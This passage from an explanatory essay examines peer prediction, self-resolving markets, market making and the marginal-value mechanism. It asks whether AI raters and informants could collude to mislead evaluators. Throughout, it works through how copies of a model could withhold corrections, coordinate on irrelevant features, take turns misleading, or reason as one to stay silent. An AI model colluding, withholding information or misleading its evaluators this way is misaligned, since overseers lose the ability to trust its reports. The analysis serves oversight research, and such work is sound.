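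Coordination between forecasters can occasionally help the evaluator. If the evaluator averages the predictions of three or more forecasters, they may all be too pessimistic about the best action, and no single forecaster can raise the average enough to correct this. Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that the problem disappears if groups can change their reports together, because the others can then expose a forecaster that is understating the action's value. This works only if the forecasters share the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, coordination would let a coalition profit by hiding its disagreements.

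## What happens when agents rate each other and no answer is known?

To pay forecasters for accuracy, an evaluator needs an outcome to score them against. Many judgements, such as whether an essay is clear or a chatbot's answer is helpful, have no such outcome, so the evaluator may have only the raters' reports. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays raters by comparing their reports with one another. It can make honesty an equilibrium, but raters may earn more in other equilibria where their reports give the evaluator no information.

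### Paying for agreement

Suppose half of all items are good, and each of two raters judges an item correctly 80 percent of the time. Their mistakes are independent. The evaluator pays each rater 1 if their reports match and 0 if they don't. Honest raters match when both are right or both are wrong, so each expects

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

A rater that lies while its partner is honest matches it only 32 percent of the time, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both raters always say "good", each earns 1 without looking at anything. This is also an equilibrium, because a rater that says "bad" when its partner always says "good" earns nothing. Economists call it uninformative, since the reports don't depend on what the raters observed.

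Paying for agreement can even discourage a lone rater from being honest. If 90 percent of items are good, a rater that judges an item bad should still expect its partner to say "good" with probability 0.62, so it earns more on average by saying "good" too.

The evaluator can correct this by paying more for agreement on the rarer report. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) describes customers who rate a plumber and expect good service 75 percent of the time. A customer whose report matches another's receives $1.54 if both are positive and $2.62 if both are negative. An honest report then earns $1 more on average than a lie, whatever service the customer received, as long as the other customer is honest. Honest customers earn an average of about $1.40, but if they all reported negatively regardless of the service, they would each earn $2.62.

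Experiments have had mixed results on whether people exploit such schemes. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) cites several experiments in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative reports.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) gives a fix that uses several items. Two raters each earn 1 if they agree about an item that both have judged. They each lose 1 if the first rater's report on a second item matches the other's report on a third. They don't know in advance which items will be used for which comparison.

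Honest raters agree about the same item with probability 0.68 and about unrelated items with probability 0.5, so each expects to earn the difference, 0.18. Raters who always say "good" agree every time in both comparisons, so they earn 0. The rule also rewards raters for reporting unpopular opinions honestly. When 90 percent of items are good, a rater who thinks an item is bad earns 0.12 on average by saying so and loses 0.12 on average by calling it good.

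This rule can fail when there are more than two grades. An essay that one rater thinks deserves a 1 out of 5 often looks like a 2 to another, so both can earn more by reporting 1 whether they think it deserves a 1 or a 2. In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) examined 104 questions from online courses where students graded each other's work. The condition that makes the rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more.

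Their alternative, correlated agreement, accounts for which grades tend to occur together. Two raters that report 1 and 2 can then earn the reward for agreement, so they gain nothing by merging the two grades. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies earns a higher reward than honest reporting, and that ignoring the item always earns a lower one. The evaluator must know which grades tend to occur together or estimate this from reports on many items.

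### Agreeing about the wrong feature

These guarantees assume that raters have nothing to coordinate on except their opinions of quality. Suppose half the answers are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If both raters call every long answer good and every short one bad, they always agree about the same item and agree about unrelated items half the time. Each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times what they would earn by rating honestly.

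A rater that goes back to judging quality while its partner still judges length earns nothing, so neither will switch alone. The share of long answers doesn't have to be exactly half. If it is q, judging by length earns 2q(1 − q), which exceeds 0.18 whenever q is between 10 and 90 percent.

| How both raters report | Pay for agreement alone | Pay after subtracting chance agreement |
|---|---|---|
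| Honestly, with independent mistakes | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always "good" | 1 | 0 |
| "Good" if the answer is long | 1 | 0.5 |
| Honestly, with identical mistakes | 1 | 0.5 |

Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism can rule this out if it pays raters based only on their reports, without prior knowledge of how their opinions are distributed. Such a mechanism cannot distinguish careful opinions from reports of an easily observed feature that follow the same pattern, and raters prefer to report the feature because it takes less effort.

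To coordinate their ratings, people would have to find a feature and settle on it. Language models trained on similar text may already respond to the same features, such as length, tone or familiar phrasing, so they may not need messages to coordinate. Similarly, in Lee's pricing experiments, sellers that used the same model opened with identical prices.

The last row of the table shows that the scheme can fail when models are related, even if they are honest. Two copies of one model that make the same mistakes agree on every item. If they rate half the items good, they earn 0.5 regardless of their accuracy, so training them on this payment would not reward greater accuracy.

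### Do models favour their relatives?

Studies of language models as judges give some idea of how similar the preferences of related models are. But a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, reports that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Each judge also favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent this bias, and revealing them reduced it by about 8 percent.

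A possible cause is that judges favour text they find predictable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. Related models are likely to find similar text predictable, so predictability could be the kind of irrelevant feature that defeats the multi-task rule.

Only some judges show this bias, however. After adjusting for answer quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Some judges' bias towards their own answers was small, but it was about as large as the 0.02 difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it could change their ranking. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families,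 but a Qwen judge was harsher on other Qwen models than the other judges were. *UDA* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, judges' bias towards their own answers ranged from −38 to +90 percent.

These results suggest that some models would agree more than the quality of the answers justifies, and a payment for agreement would reward them for it. They don't show that the judges were colluding, because the judges earned nothing from their ratings. An evaluator would have to measure each judge's bias separately, since a model's family doesn't reliably predict even the direction of the bias.

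### Paying less for unanimity

Honest raters do not always agree, because even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job. Jurca and Faltings use this fact in a scheme with at least four raters, which mainly rewards a report when all but one of the others match it.

Suppose four raters have the accuracy used above, and each earns 1 if exactly two of the other three agree with it. When the other three are honest, a rater earns 0.33 on average if it is honest too and 0.15 if it lies. If all four always say "good", or all judge by length, each earns little or nothing.

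The raters can get around this by assigning roles. If three say "good" and one says "bad" regardless of the item, each of the three has exactly two colleagues that agree with it. If the four take turns as the dissenter, they would earn 0.75 each on average, more than twice what they would earn by rating honestly. But the dissenter earns almost nothing, so it has to trust the others to compensate it or to take their own turns later.

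Jurca and Faltings prove that when all raters can assign roles beforehand, no payment scheme makes honesty the only equilibrium. If raters can compare observations before they report, no scheme can make honesty strictly better than lying.

They get stronger results when some raters stay outside the coalition and report honestly. If colluders can't share their earnings, payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do, but only when the coalition contains no more than half of the raters. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, the researchers could usually find payments that withstood a coalition of that size. Protecting against coalitions of up to a third of the raters added almost nothing to the cost, but the cost rose exponentially for larger coalitions.

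A single owner of many accounts is harder to deter because it cares only about their total earnings. Payments can still make honest reporting its best strategy, even if only one report is outside its control, as long as that report is honest. The cost of these payments again rises exponentially, this time once the owner controls more than half of the reports. If all the raters collude and share their earnings, no payment scheme works.

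A group of AI agents trained on their combined reward seems closer to the single-owner case. To set the payments, the evaluator must know how common good products are and how often raters err. The scheme also depends on having honest outsiders. If all the raters come from one model family, there may be no outsiders whose mistakes are independent.

### Checking a few answers

An evaluator that can establish the right answer for some items can more simply score a share p of the reports against known answers, again subtracting the agreement expected by chance, and pay a flat fee for the rest. Suppose examining an item costs a rater 0.1. An honest rater expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 from each check, and a rater that judges by length expects 0. Honesty is worth the effort if 0.3p ≥ 0.1, so the evaluator needs to check at least a third of the reports. If it pays ten times as much for checked reports,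 it needs to check only one in 30.

It might seem better to apply the multi-task rule to the unchecked reports instead of paying a flat fee. But raters that judge by length would then earn 0.5 on each of those. For honesty to pay both raters at least as well,

0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.1 ≥ 0.5(1 − p),

which requires checks on about 68 percent of reports, twice as many as before. Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for all the mechanisms of this type that they knew of. With a flat fee, no rater's pay depends on the others' reports, so the raters gain nothing by coordinating.

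Peer prediction still has an advantage if the evaluator only wants honesty to be one equilibrium among several. In the example, the multi-task rule achieves that without any checks.

Gao and colleagues report that a grading system based on spot checks worked well in a large class over three years. They also describe a proposal in which trusted graders check a top layer of students, who then serve as the standard for the layer below, and so on. A small number of trusted checks would then cover many more students.

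Spot checks are harder to use when raters judge work that people cannot evaluate. They also work only if raters cannot tell which items the evaluator might check. Otherwise, a model could report honestly on easy questions and collude on those it expects no human can check.

### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

When no trusted answer exists, the evaluator might use the best-informed participant's forecast instead. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) develops this idea. Agents arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. The mechanism uses the logarithmic score to pay agents according to how much closer they moved the forecast to that final value.

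The last few agents receive a flat fee. Their reports could strongly influence the final forecast, which would otherwise give them a reason to mislead the last agent. Earlier agents have less influence because later agents add new information. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough informed agents take part. They also prove that uninformative equilibria, such as everyone repeating the opening forecast, pay nothing because nobody improves on that forecast.

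The proof doesn't protect the market from a coalition that shares its earnings. Apart from the flat fees, the total payout depends only on how much closer the last paid forecast is to the final forecast than the opening forecast was. If honest agents move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8, they earn about 0.19 together. A group that moves it from 0.5 to 0.99 and keeps it there earns about 0.64, whatever the truth is. The group would have to control the later reports, since an honest agent near the end could move the forecast back.

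The theory also requires agents to have the same starting beliefs and their information to be independent conditional on the true answer. Standard prediction markets need similar assumptions, but models with common training data are unlikely to satisfy the second one because they tend to make the same mistakes.

There is little practical evidence that ordinary markets would work this way. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a conventional market that settles on its own prices a "bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market that predicted whether scientific findings would replicate and was right about 75 percent of the results. The organisers settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

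### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to language models. The method relies on the idea that a better-informed person can predict the mistakes of others. Their slides illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. Most people say 3, but the answer is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, while those who say 3 are unlikely to predict that others will say 4.

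In the mechanism, several models answer a question, and a separate model called the expert estimates how likely each answer is. To score Alice's answer, the expert estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after reading Alice's. Alice earns

log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer).

If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, Alice earns log 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting the second term works much like the penalty in the multi-task rule, because nobody earns anything if everyone gives an answer the expert already expects.

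Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward if all the models start with the same beliefs. They also prove that when starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the group is large and varied enough. In the theory, each model's only private information is its own answer, so the objection about irrelevant features still applies.

The researchers made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

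A small expert's scores could separate honest from deceptive answers even when the models it scored were more than 100 times its size. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. The proposed explanation is that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it depends more on what the other models tell it. To check that the scores weren't just rewarding similarity, Qiu and colleagues repeated the test with models from different families and found the same trend.

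The scores are less reliable as a measure of correctness. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, it was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest. The researchers note that such correlations tend to be low when each answer is either right or wrong, but this doesn't explain a negative correlation.

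Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover collusion. In their closest experiment, they used four copies of one model and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies scored higher than the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a deceptive minority scored lower, and results were mixed when three copies were deceptive. Even then, a copy generally scored higher by being honest than by switching to deception while the others' answers stayed the same.

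This tests a dishonest majority but hardly tests collusion. The deceptive copies followed a prompt and had no opportunity to agree on a story or learn what raised their scores. The training experiment used pairs of answers fixed in advance, so the model could not adapt to partners that were also learning. Models trained together might learn to include the same unusual phrase in their answers. An expert that hadn't learned to expect the phrase would assign it a low probability at first and a much higher one after reading one answer, so every model's score could rise.

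In their slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and diverse group to make collusion harder, but call this more of a heuristic than a robust solution. They list protection against collusion as future work, along with jointly training the experts and the models they score.

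## Why might training a whole market of informants at once discourage collusion?

Peer prediction pays raters based on how their reports compare with each other, so a group can profit by agreeing on something other than the truth. An evaluator could instead pay for information according to how much it improves a decision. A misleading report may seem to improve a decision at first, so the evaluator would have to delay payment until other informants had a chance to correct it. If an informant earns more by exposing a misleading report than by ignoring it, a developer could train many informants together and rely on them to keep each other honest.

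*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) proposes a reward formula meant to discourage collusion by training a whole market of informants at once. The case for it is theoretical and builds on two earlier ideas: letting a buyer inspect information without keeping it, and rewarding a model for arguments that change a prediction.

### Inspecting information before paying for it

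Someone who examines a piece of information before buying it already has it and no longer needs to pay. Sellers therefore hide information until the buyer has paid, so buyers can't tell beforehand whether it is any good. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposed a solution that uses a language model's ability to forget. In its simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar, a buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents reply with whole passages and a price for each. The buyer's agent reads the passages, pays for the ones it wants, and erases the rest from its memory, so the buyer sees only what the agent has bought.

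The researchers filled the marketplace with passages from 725 research papers and had a language model write questions based on them. They kept the best 110 questions, each with a passage known to answer it. GPT-4 bought only that passage 17 percent more often when it could read the passages than when it saw only their titles. For GPT-3.5, the increase was 5 percent. A Llama 2 agent's answers kept improving as it spent more if it could inspect passages, but stopped improving after about $50 if it couldn't.

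The Bazaar doesn't test collusion, because its sellers could not coordinate their prices. A formula set each price from an author's citation count, and the sellers could not change it.

### What inspection leaves out

Reading a passage doesn't reveal what the seller left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate this with a forecast in which an evaluator gives an event a probability of 0.1. One fact raises this to 0.4, but a second lowers it to 0.2. The event might be that a supplier misses a deadline. The first fact is that the supplier has laid off staff, and the second is that most of them worked on another product.

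If the evaluator pays as soon as it hears something, a seller that knows both facts does better by revealing only the first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, has the same weakness. Training favours the kinds of answer that people rate highly, but people can only reward what looks good to them at the time.

One remedy is to let the buyer's agent purchase further information about the information on offer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this can lead to a bad decision if the agent forgets what it bought. Suppose a buyer can eat raw beans, rice or boiled beans. It hears that beans are toxic and that rice is unhealthy, and its agent also learns that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this last fact only to decide which of the other facts to buy, and then forgets it, the buyer will eat rice, although boiled beans are better.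 In their Recursive Inspection Protocol, the agent keeps everything it has bought until the final decision. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can't expect to do better under any other protocol that uses only purchased information in this way.

That protocol suits sellers that already have the information. A model in training has to generate it, which often takes resources, and has to be rewarded for doing so. The general approach has been called reinforcement learning from market feedback. Someone making a decision buys information, perhaps with help from AI agents, and the model that supplied it receives the profit as its training reward.

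### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, had already proposed training two models against each other in a similar way. One is a market maker, which predicts what a person will conclude about a yes-or-no question. The other is an adversary, which acts like a trader trying to move the price. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The market maker predicts the probability that the person will finally give to "yes".
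2. The adversary writes an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again. These steps repeat until the prediction stops changing.
4. The person reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, and the market maker learns to predict it.

The developer then discards the adversary and uses the market maker to answer questions. If no argument can move its prediction any further, the prediction should match what the person would think after hearing everything relevant.

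Early in training, news of the layoffs might move the market maker's prediction from 0.1 to 0.4, and the correction might then lower it to 0.2. Once the market maker learns to expect the correction, the misleading report no longer moves its prediction to 0.4, so the adversary has less reason to send it.

This requires the adversary to be myopic, meaning that it maximizes only its reward for the current step. If its reward is the size of each change, an adversary that plans ahead can earn 0.3 by misleading the market maker with one fact and another 0.2 by correcting itself with the other, whereas giving both facts at once would earn only 0.1. Hubinger notes that an older scheme by Katja Grace for buying the truth from a liar had the same problem. Paul Christiano had concluded that her scheme was untenable because a liar would divide its information into tiny pieces and collect a payment for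 each. Hubinger accepts the need for myopia because he thinks almost any approach to training safe AI will require some form of it.

### Paying informants after everyone has spoken

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to decisions of any kind and change when the evaluator calculates the rewards. Informants speak in turn. After each contribution, the evaluator notes what it would do if it heard nothing more. At the end, it uses everything it has heard to judge how much each contribution improved its decision. The reward of the n-th informant is

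Rₙ = E[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) | everything said by the end] − pₙ

Here xₙ is the action the evaluator would take after n contributions, U is the value of an action to the evaluator, E denotes expected value, and pₙ is the price of the nth contribution. This is called the marginal-value mechanism.

In the supplier example, the action is a forecast. Its value is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose all prices are zero, one informant (the reporter) reveals the layoffs, and another (the corrector) knows the second fact. If the corrector says nothing, the evaluator ends with a probability of 0.4, and the reporter earns

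0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.311.

If the corrector speaks, the evaluator ends with 0.2 and uses that probability to judge both contributions:

Reporter: 0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.047

Corrector: 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.092

The reporter could also have revealed both facts itself, which would have earned it 0.044.

| What the informants do | Final probability | Reporter earns | Corrector earns | Total |
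|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter misleads, corrector is silent | 0.4 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Reporter misleads, corrector speaks | 0.2 | −0.047 | 0.092 | 0.044 |
| Reporter reveals both facts | 0.2 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 |

The total is the same in the last two rows because each contribution is measured from the decision that the previous one led to, so the decisions in between cancel out. Unlike in Grace's scheme, an informant therefore can't earn more by splitting up its information or by misleading the evaluator and then correcting itself.

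The same cancellation gives a group a reason to collude, because its total reward depends only on how much better the evaluator's final decision appears, at the end, than its initial one. The self-resolving prediction market of Srinivasan and colleagues has a similar weakness. Here the two informants earn 0.267 more in total if the corrector stays silent. The evaluator pays this extra amount even though its final forecast is 0.047 worse, given both facts, than its initial one.

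### Why the number of informants stays open

The corrector earns 0.092 by speaking and nothing by staying silent, so a lone informant with no connection to the reporter will speak. The reporter might try to prevent this by sharing its reward. If nobody corrects it, the reporter earns 0.311 instead of losing 0.047, a gain of about 0.358. It could give one corrector 0.092 and still keep most of that gain.

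The cost of buying silence grows with the number of informants that know the second fact. Only the first to reveal it would be paid, but any of them could be first, so each must be paid at least 0.092 to stay silent. Paying three of them costs 0.275 and leaves the reporter with 0.037. Paying four costs 0.366, which is more than the reporter gains from their silence. A reporter that plans ahead would pay at most two, because it could earn 0.044 by revealing both facts itself, more than it would keep after paying three.

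Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave the number of informants open because any fixed number might collude to maximise their total reward. This is possible because the mechanism, unlike Hudson's rule for forecasters, isn't zero-sum. They write that the possibility of another informant entering and undoing the agreement "should prevent collusion", but this is an informal remark that they don't prove.

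The stopping rule may weaken the argument, because it ends the process when one informant finds that it has nothing profitable to add. Read literally, this means that the reporter only has to pay the next informant in line to stay silent. To benefit from open entry, the evaluator would have to keep inviting new informants after one had declined to speak.

The argument also depends on each informant being trained on its own reward. If a developer trains the informants on their combined reward, a correction lowers that total from 0.311 to 0.044. They would learn to stay silent even without side payments, and adding more informants would make no difference.

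### What the equilibrium result covers

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove a result about informants that act separately. It describes the mechanism's subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no informant can gain by changing its own plan at any point, even one the game never reaches. The first informant considers the contributions that no later informant can profitably overturn and makes the one that looks most valuable on its own, and the other informants say nothing.

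In the supplier example, the first informant reveals both facts and earns 0.044. It expects that if it misled the evaluator, it would be corrected and lose 0.047, so it doesn't mislead and no correction takes place.

The theorem covers only one informant changing its plan at a time, so it doesn't rule out a group changing their plans together. Ruling that out would require a result about coalitions, like those Freeman and colleagues proved for forecasters. The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and that the evaluator draws the right conclusions from what it hears, but a human evaluator might find a false rebuttal more convincing than a true report. Hubinger acknowledges that market making has this problem too.

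In one respect, the model may make collusion look easier than it is, because its evaluator learns nothing from silence. If the second fact had instead supported the first and raised the probability to 0.5, the informants would have revealed it, because doing so would have raised their total reward from 0.311 to 0.511. An evaluator that knew this, and knew that they had looked into who was laid off, would take their silence as bad news and lower its forecast to 0.2. This would remove the gain from collusion. But an evaluator often consults informants because it doesn't know what there is to find out, and in that case it can't tell whether they are hiding something.

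Proving that an equilibrium exists also doesn't show that training will reach it. Developers have trained whole markets of simple programs before. In the 1999 Hayek machine, programs bid for the right to act, and the winner paid its bid to the program that had acted before it. Programs that earned more could bid more later. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) review this work in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* and suggest building similar markets from language models. They say the field most urgently needs theoretical results, including the conditions under which such markets settle down and find good solutions.

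The honest equilibrium could be difficult to reach because it depends on correctors being ready to correct misleading reports. Once reporters have learned to be honest, correctors have no misleading reports to practice on and might gradually stop checking. Misleading reports would then become profitable again, and reporters might switch back and forth between honest and misleading reports as training continues.

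### Can an informant gain by holding information back?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different doubt about training in the comments on Hubinger's post. He described a person who wants to know how many of a large number of coins landed heads but can check only one coin at a time. The person counts the heads seen so far and assumes half of the remaining coins are heads. The adversary can see every coin. It reveals one at random in each step, which changes the person's answer by half a head. The market maker can't fully anticipate these changes, because it doesn't know which coin the adversary will reveal next.

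Suppose the adversary always reveals everything, and the market maker learns to give the correct total at once. The adversary then has nothing left to change, so it earns nothing. Shah argued that it would do better to sometimes reveal a coin and sometimes say nothing, so that the market maker could never predict the final answer exactly. The adversary would profit from withholding some of its information, and the market maker might never settle on the truth.

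Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in his sense, because a myopic adversary chooses the argument that most affects the market maker as it is now and ignores how its own habits influence what the market maker will learn. Shah asked how to train an adversary to behave this way. Hubinger answered that common training methods at least don't discourage it, but that a guarantee would require further checks, such as inspecting the model's internal workings, and that it was unknown whether these would work. Shah guessed that the procedure would fail to reach the truth even with unlimited training, and said he might simulate the coin example to find out.

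The marginal-value mechanism avoids part of this problem, because an informant earns no more by releasing its information gradually. But the informant could still have a reason to ration information across questions. Its reward measures how much the evaluator's decision improves on the one the evaluator would have made alone, so an informant that teaches the evaluator how to assess suppliers can earn less from the next question about a supplier.

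Shah also pointed out that claims can support each other in a circle. Hubinger had suggested that the adversary could cite the market maker's answers to smaller questions. For example, a person who can only add two numbers could accept the total of a long list if the market maker had already given the totals of its two halves. Shah replied that this works only if each claim rests on simpler ones, down to something the person can check. Otherwise, an adversary could justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and vice versa. Hubinger agreed that the questions must get smaller at each step, but thought a person could in principle ensure this for anything a computer can work out. Shah doubted that people could do so in practice.

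### Would copies of one model compete?

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that the informants are copies of the model in training, all with the same information, and that the evaluator can start as many as it wants. These assumptions make the threat of correction credible, because if the reporter knows about the other product, so does every copy that might follow it. Informants from different developers would have more independent habits, but some might not know the fact needed for a correction.

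Copies may not act as independently as the argument requires. Two copies that read the same conversation will tend to make the same decision, so if one stays silent, the next probably will too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which helps a little. If each copy has a 5 percent chance of correcting a misleading report, 20 copies give a 64 percent chance that at least one will, and 60 copies give about 95 percent. But if training has reduced each copy's chance to zero, adding copies won't help. Uniformity is a realistic concern, because sellers that used the same model in Lee's experiments often opened with identical prices.

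How the developer assigns rewards may matter more than whether the informants are copies. Copies share one set of parameters, but the developer can still reward each contribution separately. In that case, a copy that can correct a misleading report earns 0.092 by speaking and nothing by staying silent. If the developer instead gives every contribution the total reward for the whole conversation, the same copy earns 0.044 by speaking and 0.311 by staying silent.

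Instructions can also give copies separate goals. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes simulated asset markets in which 20 copies of one model traded with each other. The researchers told each copy to maximise its own profit and didn't tell it who the other traders were. An evaluator could instruct informants the same way, but a copy might still guess that the others were copies that would reason as it did.

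Such a copy could treat its decision as a choice for all of them. Suppose each of two copies is equally likely to be the reporter or the corrector. If both mislead as reporter and stay silent as corrector, each earns 0.156 per question on average. If both reveal everything as reporter, each earns 0.022. A copy that reasons this way will prefer silence, even if it has never communicated with the others and expects no side payment. Hubinger's definition of myopia would exclude this reasoning, but the developer would again need a way to check that the copies meet it.

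### Repeated questions and memory

Over many questions, informants can also collude by taking turns. Suppose n informants with the same information face a series of questions like the one about the supplier, and chance decides who reports first each time. They follow a grim trigger. The reporter misleads the evaluator and the others stay silent, but if anyone ever makes a correction, every later reporter reveals both facts. Each informant then earns 0.311/n per question on average while the agreement lasts, and 0.044/n after it ends. A corrector gains 0.092 once and gives up 0.267/n on every later question. Silence is worthwhile if

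δ/(1 − δ) × 0.267/n ≥ 0.092,

where δ is the discount factor.

For two informants, this requires a discount factor of about 0.41, compared with 0.5 for the two sellers in the first section. The threshold rises to 0.63 for five informants and 0.77 for ten. At a discount factor of 0.95, which Keppo and colleagues gave their patient sellers, up to 55 informants could sustain the agreement. Four potential correctors were enough to make side payments too expensive on a single question, but preventing collusion takes far more when the same informants meet repeatedly.

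Newcomers threaten such an agreement more than a large membership does. An informant that answers only one question gets none of the later rewards, so it will take the 0.092. An evaluator can easily create newcomers by starting a fresh copy of the informant for each question, with no memory of earlier questions and no reward that depends on later ones.

This removes the threat of retaliation between questions while the model is in use, but training carries habits from one question to the next even if the copies remember nothing. Sellers trained together have sometimes kept prices high without memory of past rounds.

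### When a correction costs too much

The calculations so far assume that corrections are free. If it costs more than 0.092 to find out who the supplier laid off, no informant will correct the misleading report, and it will succeed without any collusion. A smaller cost still makes collusion cheaper than it would be if corrections were free, because correctors will accept less to stay silent. If a correction costs 0.05, for example, a corrector earns only about 0.042 from it and will accept that much instead. The reporter could then afford to pay eight potential correctors instead of three.

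High costs can also keep true information from the evaluator. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which the evaluator chooses between A and B. B is better, but the evaluator initially prefers A. One informant can cheaply make B look better, and another can cheaply rebut this, making A look better again. A third contribution would defeat the rebuttal, but it costs 100, and B is worth only 1 more than A.

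If the first informant speaks, someone will earn about 1 by making the rebuttal, and the first informant will lose about 1. Nobody will spend 100 to earn 1 by defending the first informant's statement. So the first informant says nothing, and the evaluator chooses A. If the informants agreed to withhold the rebuttal, they would earn more together and the evaluator would make the better choice. That agreement wouldn't count as collusion, since it harms nobody. A rule that encouraged as many corrections as possible could therefore make some decisions worse.

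Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their mechanism doesn't always produce the best information. They hope to prove that the evaluator's loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer. In this example, that limit would be 100, but the evaluator can lose only 1, so the guarantee would be useful only when true claims cost little to defend.

### Experiments with prompted models

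The experiments so far test whether criticism improves answers. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with 16 language models on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. They prompted the models but didn't train them. In each test, the same model acted as market maker, giving an answer and a probability, and as trader, writing an argument meant to change that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other, or after the market maker gave ten judgments.

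The researchers compared the accuracy of the models' first and final answers. For the Qwen family, accuracy rose by between 6 and 10 percent on average, depending on the questions. The GPT and Llama families gained less, and both became slightly less accurate on questions about justice. OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each lost accuracy on four of the five question sets. The comparison can't show how much of any gain came from the trader's arguments, because a model might also improve just by reconsidering its answer.

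Gho and colleagues assumed the market maker and the trader would both act in good faith, and didn't explore deceptive behaviour. The trader followed its instructions whatever the result, so it had no reward to protect by staying silent. Since the same model always played both parts, the experiment also doesn't show what happens when the market maker and the trader are different models.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) offers a measure that could help compare such schemes. It is the difference between the score an agent earns by arguing for the true answer and the score it earns by arguing for a false one. For example, if a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to an honest agent's answer and 0.6 to a dishonest agent's, honesty has an advantage of ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. The researchers mention market making but didn't test it.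 They tested debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers, on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Debate gave honest agents the largest advantage of the methods they tried. Honesty had less of an advantage when the judge could question a single agent with no opponent than when the judge decided alone.

These results support the view that an evaluator benefits from hearing an opponent, but the researchers assigned each debater a side, so the opponent always objected. The open-entry argument is about whether an informant will choose to object when it could earn more by staying silent, perhaps through a share of later rewards. Testing that would require agents that learn from what they earn, and the agents in both experiments only followed prompts.

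## Does training agents together make collusion more or less likely?

Joint training means training several agents in the same environment at the same time, so that each learns against the others as they change. It has been proposed as a way to keep informants from misleading, but the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues learned to charge high prices when trained this way. Most of the evidence on which result to expect comes from simulated sellers. It suggests that four training choices matter: whether agents earn separate rewards or share one, whether they keep the same partners, what they remember of past rounds, and whether newcomers can enter.

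### Separate or pooled rewards

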